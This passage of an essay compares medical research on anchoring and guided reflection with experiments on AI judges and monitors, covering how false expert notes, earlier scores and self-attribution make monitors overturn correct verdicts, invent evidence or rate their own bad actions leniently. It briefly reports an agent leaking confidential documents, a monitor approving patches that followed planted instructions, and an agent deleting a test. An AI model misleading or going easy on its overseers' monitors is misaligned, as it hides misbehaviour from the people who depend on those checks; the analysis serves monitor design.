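In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) tested whether doctors grow less careful with a source that is usually right. Half of the 38 residents judged four correct suggestions and then four incorrect ones, and the other half did the reverse. Both groups scored the same. But four correct suggestions are far fewer than a doctor would see in years of working with a reliable triage nurse, or than the thousands of correct labels a first-pass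 monitor might produce.

### The ECG before or after the history

Doctors can also form a first impression themselves. *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial with 52 cardiology residents in the Netherlands. Each resident diagnosed the same 12 chest-pain cases, chosen because they were ambiguous. One group saw the electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and gave a diagnosis, then read the patient's history and gave another. The other group read the history first. Two cardiologists scored each diagnosis as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0), without knowing which group it came from.

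| | ECG first | History first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the first part | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy after both parts | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Seconds spent on the ECG | 64 | 40 |
| Seconds spent on the history | 65 | 61 |

The residents who started with the ECG did much worse at first and then caught up completely. With so few residents, the results are consistent with a true difference of up to about eight percentage points, but they rule out a large lasting effect. Knowing the history also helped residents read the ECG faster without losing accuracy. Early context can therefore be useful, which weakens the case for withholding it from everyone.

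Tio and colleagues found that residents who spent longer on the second part improved more, and they advise taking time over the history. The correlation was 0.60, but it was calculated across both groups. The ECG-first group spent longer on the second part and also had far more room to improve, so the order alone could have produced much of the correlation.

The trial made it easy to abandon a bad first diagnosis. Residents knew they had only half the information, and after seeing just the ECG, their average confidence in their diagnosis was only 54 out of 100. Everyone then received the rest of the evidence, whether or not they would have asked for it, and had to give a diagnosis again. In the brain-tumour case, a biopsy supported the diagnosis and a team had endorsed it, and nobody had to diagnose the patient again when the new scans arrived.

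### A false note for a judge with tools

An AI judge that can check the evidence with tools should depend less on earlier verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks. The judges received each agent's full transcript and, depending on the task, tools to query the finished database, inspect the files, run the tests or search the web. The five datasets covered database changes, file organisation, web research, command-line work and repairs to real software, with about 980 transcripts per judge.

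Each judge first assessed every transcript three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then ran the judge three more times with a note added to its instructions that contradicted that verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed it and was confident that some requirements remained unmet. If the judge had failed the work, the note claimed that the expert had found it met every requirement. Automated checks established which verdict was correct.

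A flip is harmful if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and helpful if it does the reverse. The percentages below come from the paper's counts across all five datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Harmful flips, of right verdicts | Helpful flips, of wrong verdicts | Accuracy with a contradicting note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
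| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues put the share of correct verdicts overturned at up to 40%, but it could be higher on individual datasets. On database tasks, Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts.

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four models without a note, but it changed its verdict most often when given one. If it had received notes only when its verdict was right, its accuracy would have fallen to 47.0%. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 switched from right to wrong 78 times and from wrong to right 81 times, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. It had also produced the agent transcripts in two of the five datasets, and leniency towards its own work may partly explain why it kept to its verdicts there.

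Notes that claimed failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes that claimed success. On web research, failure notes overturned 53% of correct passes, while success notes overturned 14% of correct fails. Four datasets showed this pattern, but on software repairs it reversed, with failure notes overturning 21% and success notes 36%. A monitor that reacted similarly would raise more false alarms after a false accusation and miss more misbehavior after a false all-clear. The exact rates may differ for monitors, though, because these verdicts were about whether an agent finished its task, not whether it misbehaved.

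Averaged across judges and datasets, judges overturned 31% of their correct verdicts after reading the confident expert's note, but 11% when the note's writer admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete.

Another experiment shows what may happen as a label becomes more settled. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 transcripts of failed tasks and a fixed list of error types, and asked which errors each transcript contained. They then added notes claiming that the listed errors were present, and counted how many errors Sonnet now marked that it had previously left unmarked.

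| Change in the note | Share of the remaining boxes ticked |
|---|---|
| An automated checker found the errors "possibly" / "likely" / "definitely" present | 22% / 41% / 62% |
| The claim came from another AI judge / an automated checker / a domain expert | 38% / 54% / 80% |
| An expert said the errors should be verified / said they were present | 22% / 65% |

Suppose a first-pass monitor writes "possibly gaming", a summary shortens this to "gaming", and the next system attributes it to "the review team". Going by these results, the claim is now much more persuasive, even though no one has reread the transcript. The experiment had no answer key for the individual boxes, so some of the added ticks may have been right.

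### Three ways to end up agreeing

To find out how the note changed a judge's work, Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare the judge's run with the note to its run without it. The models sorted each harmful flip into one of three types:

- Over-trust: the judge reaches the right conclusion from its own evidence and then defers to the note. In one database task, the agent had to add 200 customer records. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and failed the work because the expert had said so.
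- Hallucination: the judge invents evidence or a requirement to support the note. One agent had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge found all nine in the right place, but decided that the agent had worked in the wrong copy of the directory, although its own check showed that this was the directory it was supposed to assess.
- Under-investigation: the judge searches less well and stops at the first sign that the note is right. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and rated the work 25% complete. After a note that the work was finished, it never counted them and gave a rating of 95%.

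Over-trust accounted for 67% of harmful flips by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Opus. (The paper calls the Opus judge version 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.) The two open models had a more even mix of the three types.

It is unclear why over-trust dominates in the Claude judges. Brown and colleagues note that earlier research found larger models more inclined to agree with the views put to them. But the only two proprietary judges are both from Anthropic, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ability from that of Anthropic's training. A simpler cause may also contribute. A capable judge usually finds the decisive evidence, so a larger share of its agreements with false notes than a weaker judge's will come from overriding that evidence rather than missing it.

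The models' classification is imperfect. Three people independently labelled 97 of the harmful flips without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models agreed with them on 74% of cases but found nearly three times as many hallucinations. The human labels support the main finding but suggest that judges invent evidence less often than the models' figures imply.

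Some over-trust is hard to call a mistake, because an expert's opinion is evidence and nobody told the judges that this expert did not exist. But they could still give the opinion too much weight. In the customer-records case, the judge was 99% confident of success without the note and 70% confident of failure with it. Taken literally, those figures mean the judge treated the expert as about 230 times as likely to report a failure when the work had failed as when it had succeeded. Stated confidences are rough, but few human reviewers are that reliable, and this one gave no reasons.

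Among cases they had judged correctly without a note, the Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. For the two open models, the correlation was negative. The researchers did not assign the number of turns, so these results do not show that extra checking makes a Claude judge worse. A judge that notices a conflict between the note and its own findings may take more turns trying to reconcile them. In the customer-records case, the judge had already called the evidence clear when it went back to recount the records in light of the expert's claim. Harder cases probably also take more turns and leave more room for doubt.

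Still, the result suggests that a minimum evidence requirement would not fix every early verdict. It could have helped the judge that never counted the employees, but it would not have helped the judge that checked all 200 customer records and then deferred.

The note sometimes improved the investigation. One agent claimed a film appeared on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked automated visitors. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note saying the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list and saw the film was missing. About a third of the helpful flips involved a new and decisive check like this. In another 38% the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in 29% it deferred to a note that happened to be right.

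### What a warning gains and loses

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6:

- The guard instruction is one line telling the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable or adversarial, and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- The learned skill is a page of advice drawn from the judge's own past failures, such as checking each requirement against the files and ignoring any stated outcome.
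- The evidence checklist makes the judge work out the requirements for itself and cite something specific that it observed for each one.
- The sufficiency gate is a second pass without tools, which overturns a "fail" verdict that does not cite a specific observed failure.

| | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy of an 80% judge facing a contradicting note |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18% | 30% | 71.6% |
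| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 78.4% |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 76.2% |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | 73.0% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 71.0% |

The last column is a calculation from the measured flip rates. Let *a* be the monitor's accuracy before it reads the note. It can lose only verdicts that were right and gain only verdicts that were wrong, so a contradicting note changes its accuracy by

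- −0.18*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*) without the guard
- −0.05*a* + 0.12(1 − *a*) with it

At *a* = 0.8, the note lowers accuracy by 8.4 percentage points without the guard and by 1.6 with it. The two expressions are equal at about *a* = 0.58. Below that, the monitor is wrong so often that it loses more from ignoring good corrections than it gains from resisting bad ones. By the same calculation, the evidence checklist helps only when *a* is above about 0.85. Removing the note would leave the 80% monitor at 80%, which is better than any of the remedies.

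These results depend on the note always opposing the judge's own verdict, which made the note right only when the judge was wrong, or about a quarter of the time. Real triage notes should be right much more often. Suppose a monitor and the notes it receives are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The unguarded monitor would get 56% of these disputed cases right, and the guarded one 53.5%. For this monitor, the guard would help only if the notes were right less than about 74% of the time.

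The baseline is also uncertain. The remedies experiment uses baseline harmful and helpful flip rates of 18% and 30%, but the counts for the same judge in the main experiment give 11% and 33%, and the paper does not explain the difference. At the main experiment's rates, an 80% monitor would score 78.0% without any remedy, and the guard would improve that score by almost nothing. The researchers also knew what kind of note the judge would face when they wrote the guard, so it may work less well against an early verdict in another form.

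Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, which a developer may not want. If a miss is much worse, a guard that stops the monitor from relying on a false all-clear is more useful than one that stops it from relying on a false accusation. The sensible way to choose between guards is to measure both kinds of flip, in both directions, using the notes the monitor will receive in practice.

### Scores left over from earlier rounds

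An early verdict can be a score with no expert's name attached. Some systems ask a model to revise its work until a judge's score is high enough, and the old score may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the revision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, with 192,000 calls in total. The judges rated each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 counted as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt said the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random between 0 and just under 4, so it contained no information about the text.

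Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings when they could see that an earlier version had failed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings dropped by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. Acceptance rates fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. A system that keeps revising until the judge accepts could therefore do extra rounds of work only because the judge can see the earlier failure.

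On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 usually gave the text a 5 when the prompt left out the earlier score and a 4 when the prompt included it, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Ordinary anchoring should pull the rating further down when the earlier score is lower, so GPT-4.1 may have reacted more to the earlier rejection itself than to the number. On a summarising task, however, its rating rose by about a quarter of a point for each extra point in the earlier score. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score, because the prompt that included it also added the attempt number.

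The researchers then used real marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the 222 messages that an older model had misclassified when it judged them without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it could see the label. For 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. All the labels shown in both groups were wrong, so the figures do not include cases where a correct label would have helped.

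Telling the judge to ignore the old information removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages but did not help on the summarising task. There, asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt where possible. The arithmetic above also supports leaving them out, unless the earlier verdicts are good enough to be worth reading.

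A developer cannot rely on the judge's explanation to reveal the problem. The Claude judge that deferred over the customer records wrote that it was doing so, but other judges do not. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers, and attached labels about who had written each one, or when. On 100 factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, and 42% of the time when the researchers swapped the dates. Neither model mentioned a label in its reasons under any condition. Both models are now old and gave only brief explanations, so newer judges may be more likely to disclose such influences. But a developer who wants to know whether an early verdict matters should compare the judge's verdicts with and without it.

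### Evidence gathered with the verdict in view

Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, found a case where hiding an early verdict from the final judge failed as a remedy. They audited a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, an AI investigator gathers evidence about it, and another model finds relevant regulations. An AI judge then decides whether to flag the transaction.

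The researchers first gave the judge identical evidence with different risk scores. On real transactions, Llama 3.1 8B flagged every case at a score of 0.9 and none at 0.1. Relying on the score was somewhat reasonable here, because the transaction data consist of anonymous numbers that a language model can hardly interpret, and the detector is fairly good. But when the researchers wrote cases with plain facts and attached a misleading score, Llama 3.1 8B still followed the score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. All three models are small or old by late 2026 standards.

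In the next test, the judge evaluated 80 legal transactions without seeing their risk scores, half of which were high and half low.

| Legal transactions flagged | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, score visible | 86% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, score hidden | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, score visible | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, score hidden | 72% | 37% |

Without the score, Llama flagged everything, which suggests it had been relying on the score. Qwen still flagged the high-scoring transactions about twice as often, even though it could no longer see the scores and all the transactions were legal.

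Chaughule and colleagues trace this to the investigator, which had seen the scores while it gathered the evidence. They tested whether the score could be predicted from the form of the evidence, such as the number of wallets the investigator had looked up, the number of tool errors it had hit and whether it had run out of steps. Given one high-scoring and one low-scoring transaction, these features would identify the high-scoring one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The search for regulations had also depended on the score. On the written cases, that search found 14% of the relevant clauses, while searches based on the facts of the case found 52%.

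The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. High-scoring transactions may involve more wallets and more complicated records, in which case an investigator would look up more of them even without a score. Repeating the investigation with the score hidden would distinguish between the two causes. The judge's copying also had little effect on the system's final flags, because a later check rejected most of what the judge flagged and a fixed rule produced most of the remaining flags.

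The same problem could arise with the deleted test. Suppose a first-pass monitor decides that the deletion was a benign clean-up. It searches for the feature, finds that the name no longer appears in the program, and sends the result to a second monitor. It never opens the file history, because a benign clean-up gives it no reason to. Even if a developer removes the word "benign" before the hand-over, the second monitor receives only the evidence that the first monitor's verdict led it to collect. The second monitor has to do some of its own searching for its blinded reading to be independent.

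That takes more computing time, and a developer may not want to repeat the whole search for every action. Passing on findings instead of conclusions would take less. Ly and colleagues suggest something similar for emergency departments, where the entry could give a patient's symptoms without a diagnosis. A first-pass monitor could report that the agent deleted the login test, that it called the test obsolete, that a search for the feature found nothing, and that nobody has opened the file history. The second monitor would then have most of the useful context, including where to look next.

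## Reviewing one's own verdict

A second monitor takes extra computing time, and a small hospital may have no second doctor on duty. Having whoever reached the verdict go over it again takes the fewest resources. Doctors have a structured way of doing this, which researchers have tested since 2008. Language models can also review their own work, but how well they do it depends heavily on whether they start from a fresh context.

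### Guided reflection step by step

In guided reflection, a doctor writes down the findings for and against each candidate diagnosis. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, describe the steps:

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if the diagnosis were right, but are not.
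5. Write down an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for any others.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

Their example is a 48-year-old former smoker who suddenly started coughing and felt breathless and tight-chested while climbing the stairs. He had had two similar attacks that month, and both had passed with rest. His lungs wheezed, but his chest X-ray was clear. A fourth-year medical student filled in a table for him, shortened here:

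| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, breathlessness, attacks after exercise that pass | First attacks in middle age, no allergies, no family history | Visible effort to breathe, slow breathing out | 1 |
| Blood clot in the lung | Wheezing, breathlessness, chest tightness | Normal breathing rate, clear X-ray | Coughing up blood, recent immobility | 2 |
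| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Wheezing, breathlessness, long history of smoking | Symptoms come and go | Persistent cough, phlegm | 3 |

Wheezing and breathlessness support all three diagnoses, so neither helps much in choosing among them. A doctor who thought only of asthma could easily count both as strong evidence for it. The fourth column is the most unusual part of the method, because people rarely notice a missing symptom unless they have asked what a diagnosis predicts.

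### The 2010 experiment on availability bias

*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this kind of review corrects errors caused by a recent case. Availability bias means overestimating how likely something is because it comes easily to mind. For example, a doctor who has just seen hepatitis may diagnose it in the next patient with yellow skin.

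The participants were 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. They first judged the diagnoses of six written cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they diagnosed those four cases again using reflection. The table shows average scores out of four.

| | Other cases, quick | Look-alike cases, quick | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
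|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alikes, and reflection made up most of the difference. They had also given the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it. But the first-year residents did better on the look-alikes than on the other cases, the opposite of what availability bias predicts. Reflection still improved their scores, so its benefit may have little to do with undoing a bias.

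The experiment also had no group that simply looked at the cases again, so some of the improvement could come from residents having a second try and more time.

Later attempts to produce the bias had mixed results. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, had 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about one disease. Six hours later, their accuracy was 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease and 0.70 on other comparable cases. However, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) used the 2010 method with 117 residents and found no significant bias. When the bias does occur, reflection does not always correct it. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (2023) cites an experiment in which reflection sometimes failed on dengue fever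 cases.

### Knowing what separates look-alike diseases

*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) then tested whether doctors resist a misleading case better when they know which findings distinguish similar diseases. In the study, 91 Brazilian residents did a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. They filled in reflection tables, marked which findings pointed to only one disease, and compared their tables with ones completed by experts. A week later, they saw a case meant to bias them and then diagnosed new look-alike cases of both jaundice and chronic diarrhoea, without being told to reflect.

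The results are easiest to read when sorted by what each resident had practised:

| | Accuracy after a misleading case | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases the resident had practised | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Diseases the resident had not practised | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The misleading case barely reduced the accuracy of residents who had practised, but it reduced the others' accuracy by about a third. Without a misleading case, practice made no significant difference. The residents took the test only a week after practising, so nobody knows how long the protection lasts.

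Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, tested 62 Dutch residents on how well they could recognise the findings that separate similar diseases. On four look-alike cases, the half who knew more gave the misleading diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both groups spent about 79 seconds per case, so the better-informed residents did not do better by thinking for longer. The researchers measured knowledge and did not assign it, so these residents may have differed in other ways.

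These findings complicate the claim by Graber and colleagues that inadequate knowledge seldom causes diagnostic errors. A doctor can know a disease well and still not know the one finding that rules it out, and a reviewer may later call the resulting error premature closure. Similarly, a monitor may know a great deal about software and still not know that a day-old test is rarely obsolete. The reference guide that Feng and colleagues gave their models supplied this kind of knowledge and prevented far more early diagnoses than a general check on the evidence did.

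### How large the benefit is

*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies published between 2000 and 2016, involving 4,380 medical professionals. Guided reflection was the only intervention with good enough data to combine across studies. Its effect size was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52).

An effect size of this kind normally gives the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary. If that is what 0.38 means here, a typical doctor who reflects does better than about 65% of doctors who do not. In one trial of medical students, the standard deviation of individual accuracy was about 25 percentage points. With that spread, 0.38 is a gain of roughly 10 points (confidence interval 6 to 13), or about one more correct diagnosis in every ten cases. That is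 well worth having if the review takes a few minutes and the illness is serious.

The effect of reflection varies widely between cases. Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, had 42 Brazilian residents diagnose 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection helped with the complex cases and made no difference to the simple ones. In a later study that Mamede and Schmidt describe, reflection improved residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35%. For medical students, reflection improved accuracy on the simple cases but reduced it on the same complex ones. Reflection seems to help when a case is hard enough that the first answer is unreliable, but not so hard that the person lacks the knowledge to find a better one.

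Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) found that guided reflection did not make medical students' diagnoses more accurate (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). They gave 186 students four cases each. A control group wrote down a first impression, while two other groups filled in reflection tables with room for either two or six alternatives.

| | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis somewhere in the table |
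|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 0.47 | 0.47 | – |
| Two alternatives | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Six alternatives | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

The students often found the right diagnosis and then chose another. Of the 70 times they changed their minds, 30 helped and 40 hurt, a split that could easily be due to chance. Students asked for six alternatives instead of two gave only about one more on average and were no more likely to include the right one. As with the students in Berlin, part of the difficulty was choosing from the list, which a longer list did not make easier.

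Ilgen and colleagues, who tested almost 400 clinicians, also got a null result. Mamede and Schmidt object that the experiment asked for three diagnoses at the start and only then for the evidence. They think a doctor should begin with one diagnosis and use the findings that contradict it to arrive at the next. This is plausible, and their 2017 review, *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, also found that reflection helped most when the instructions confronted doctors with evidence from the case. But Lambe and colleagues had their participants start with a single diagnosis, so the order of the steps cannot explain every failure.

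A 2020 experiment by Mamede's own group poses a greater challenge to the method. Doctors who went through a case a second time improved as much as those who followed the full procedure. In earlier studies, telling doctors to be careful or analytical on their first reading had not helped. The benefit may therefore come from returning to the evidence after reaching a diagnosis, and the table may be one of several ways to make people do that.

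Two other limits matter for anyone copying the method. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (2019), students who reflected on skin lesions diagnosed them more accurately, but their confidence was no better at predicting whether they were right. Nearly all of this research also uses written cases that already contain every finding needed for the diagnosis. Real doctors have to decide what to look for, as do monitors that can request files.

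### A model rating its own action

Developers often have a model review its own work by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the code it has just written is safe to merge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested what this does to the review. They used ten models and four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, and had the models rate the same action in different positions in a conversation:

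- In a fresh context, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- In the same turn, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.
- In a later turn, the action stood in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

In one task, the model wrote a patch for a bug in real software and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed whether it was. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Unlike a miss rate, AUROC does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold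 for flagging.

In a fresh context the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. The monitor therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order when it started fresh, and 8 to 11 pairs in 100 when it reviewed its own earlier reply. The model and the patches were the same throughout, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the drop. (The paper names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor in one place and GPT-5 in another.)

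The ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones, and the two sets of ratings now overlap, so no threshold can separate the good patches from the bad. A stricter threshold would have fixed the problem if the model had raised its ratings of everything it wrote by the same amount.

The other tasks had no answer key as reliable as a test suite, but the ratings shifted in the same direction. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch that followed instructions planted in the code. In a simulation where the model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

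Models' ratings depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, and telling a model who wrote the patch hardly changed them. When Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a fresh context and attributed them to the model itself, another model or nobody in particular, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. So a developer cannot test for the problem or solve it by changing who the prompt says wrote the patch.

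A larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias either. The researchers varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code, and the bias was weaker with longer reasoning only in some cases. They suggest the weaker bias may arise because long reasoning makes the exchange look less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss it

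A developer would normally test a monitor on stored actions with known labels. Khullar and colleagues did this too, inserting patches from elsewhere into the conversation as if the monitor had written them. The AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn formats, so the monitor looked as good as it did in a fresh context. The bias was strongest when the model rated its own output and often disappeared when it rated another model's work.

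On one set of fixed essays, seven of the ten models even judged a text more harmful on average when it was presented as their own. But fixed examples don't always hide the bias, which did appear with stored examples of phishing emails and other computer-use tasks.

This matters for choosing a threshold. Suppose a developer finds that approving every patch rated 7 or higher lets through 2% of the bad ones in a stored test set. If the monitor then rates its own bad patches two points higher in real use, many more will pass, and the test results won't show it. To measure the true miss rate, the developer has to have the model generate actions and then review them in the format it will use after release.

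Khullar and colleagues caution that their tasks were short and simple. They did not study agents that work for hours, where the action under review may be far back in the conversation or appear only in a summary. The bias could be weaker in those agents because the model no longer has its own words in view, or stronger because it has done much more work based on them.

### Correcting other people's errors

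In 2023, before these experiments, Huang and colleagues reported that language models corrected their own reasoning poorly unless an external source, such as an answer key, showed when they were wrong. Those models had little training in self-correction, and developers have since trained for it directly. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists several methods that have improved self-correction, including reinforcement learning and training a model to verify its own answers.

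Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, helps explain both the early failures and the improvement. He inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is the share of its ability to recover that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

- blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

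The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The models could usually correct the errors but did not start to. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. He traces the problem to ordinary training examples, which hardly ever show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. In the datasets he examined that were generated by reasoning models, the typical example used words or phrases such as "wait" or "however" 30 to 170 times. Training one of the ordinary models on 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the blind spot by 76%.

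Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up. A user who writes "What is 1 + 1? The answer is 3" is more or less inviting a correction, whereas nobody has asked the model to review its own reply. Tsui's experiment therefore mostly measures whether a model starts to check itself. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating every time, so their models always checked, but still rated their own bad work too generously. The training that taught models to say "wait" has helped them start checking, but the results for GPT-5 and other reasoning models suggest that it has not fixed their overly generous ratings.

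Tsui also looked at errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When he showed the models the same errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Most of the rest may have been beyond their knowledge. A fresh context can help only with errors the model can recognise, and on this evidence those may be a small share of its natural mistakes. The share was probably much higher for the patches in the other study, where the model could tell good patches from bad almost perfectly in a fresh context.

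### When the first answer stays in view

A monitor that reviews its own verdict is in a slightly different position from an agent that reviews its own code, because it is reconsidering a judgement about someone else's action. The closest experiment is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). Models chose which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then received advice from an imaginary second model with a stated accuracy and could change their answer. In half the conditions they could see their first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

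Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it or was blank, the model never changed it. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it, although this added no information about the city.

More changes of verdict are not necessarily better. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random, since an unsure model can answer differently each time it is asked. But this randomness shows a developer which cases are uncertain, such as one that a monitor labels "benign" on one reading and "misbehaviour" on the next. A monitor that can see its first verdict tends to repeat it, which hides the uncertainty.

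The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 75% sure of one of two answers, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses the other. The odds that the model is right fall from 3:1 to about 1.3:1, so it should be 56% sure and keep its answer. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested lost more confidence than such a calculation justifies, much as the judges in the previous section gave way to an expert's note. A developer who tries to overcome a monitor's attachment to its first verdict by telling it that the verdict is probably wrong may therefore get too many reversals, whereas hiding the verdict avoids both problems.

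The main model was small, and all the models tested are old by late 2026 standards, so the exact rates will differ for current monitors.

### Which steps a monitor can use

A model can easily fill in a reflection table, but some steps help it more than others. In the deleted-test example, when the monitor lists findings in favour of a benign clean-up, it repeats the agent's own note that the test was obsolete, which it had already accepted. Listing findings against a benign clean-up helps only if the monitor has opened the file history.

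Findings that are expected but absent should be the most valuable. If the feature is gone, there should be an earlier change that removed it, and the program should no longer mention it. A monitor with access to the files can check for such evidence, whereas a doctor working from a written case can only note that it is missing. AI judges have been poor at noticing omissions by themselves, so a guide to common actions could list the findings to expect.

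Guided reflection ends with the most likely diagnosis, but a monitor has to decide whether misbehaviour is probable enough to flag. In the deleted-test example, a monitor that followed the doctors' procedure exactly would not flag the deletion, because benign clean-up remains the most likely explanation. The monitor's last step should instead be to compare the total probability of misbehaviour with the flagging threshold.

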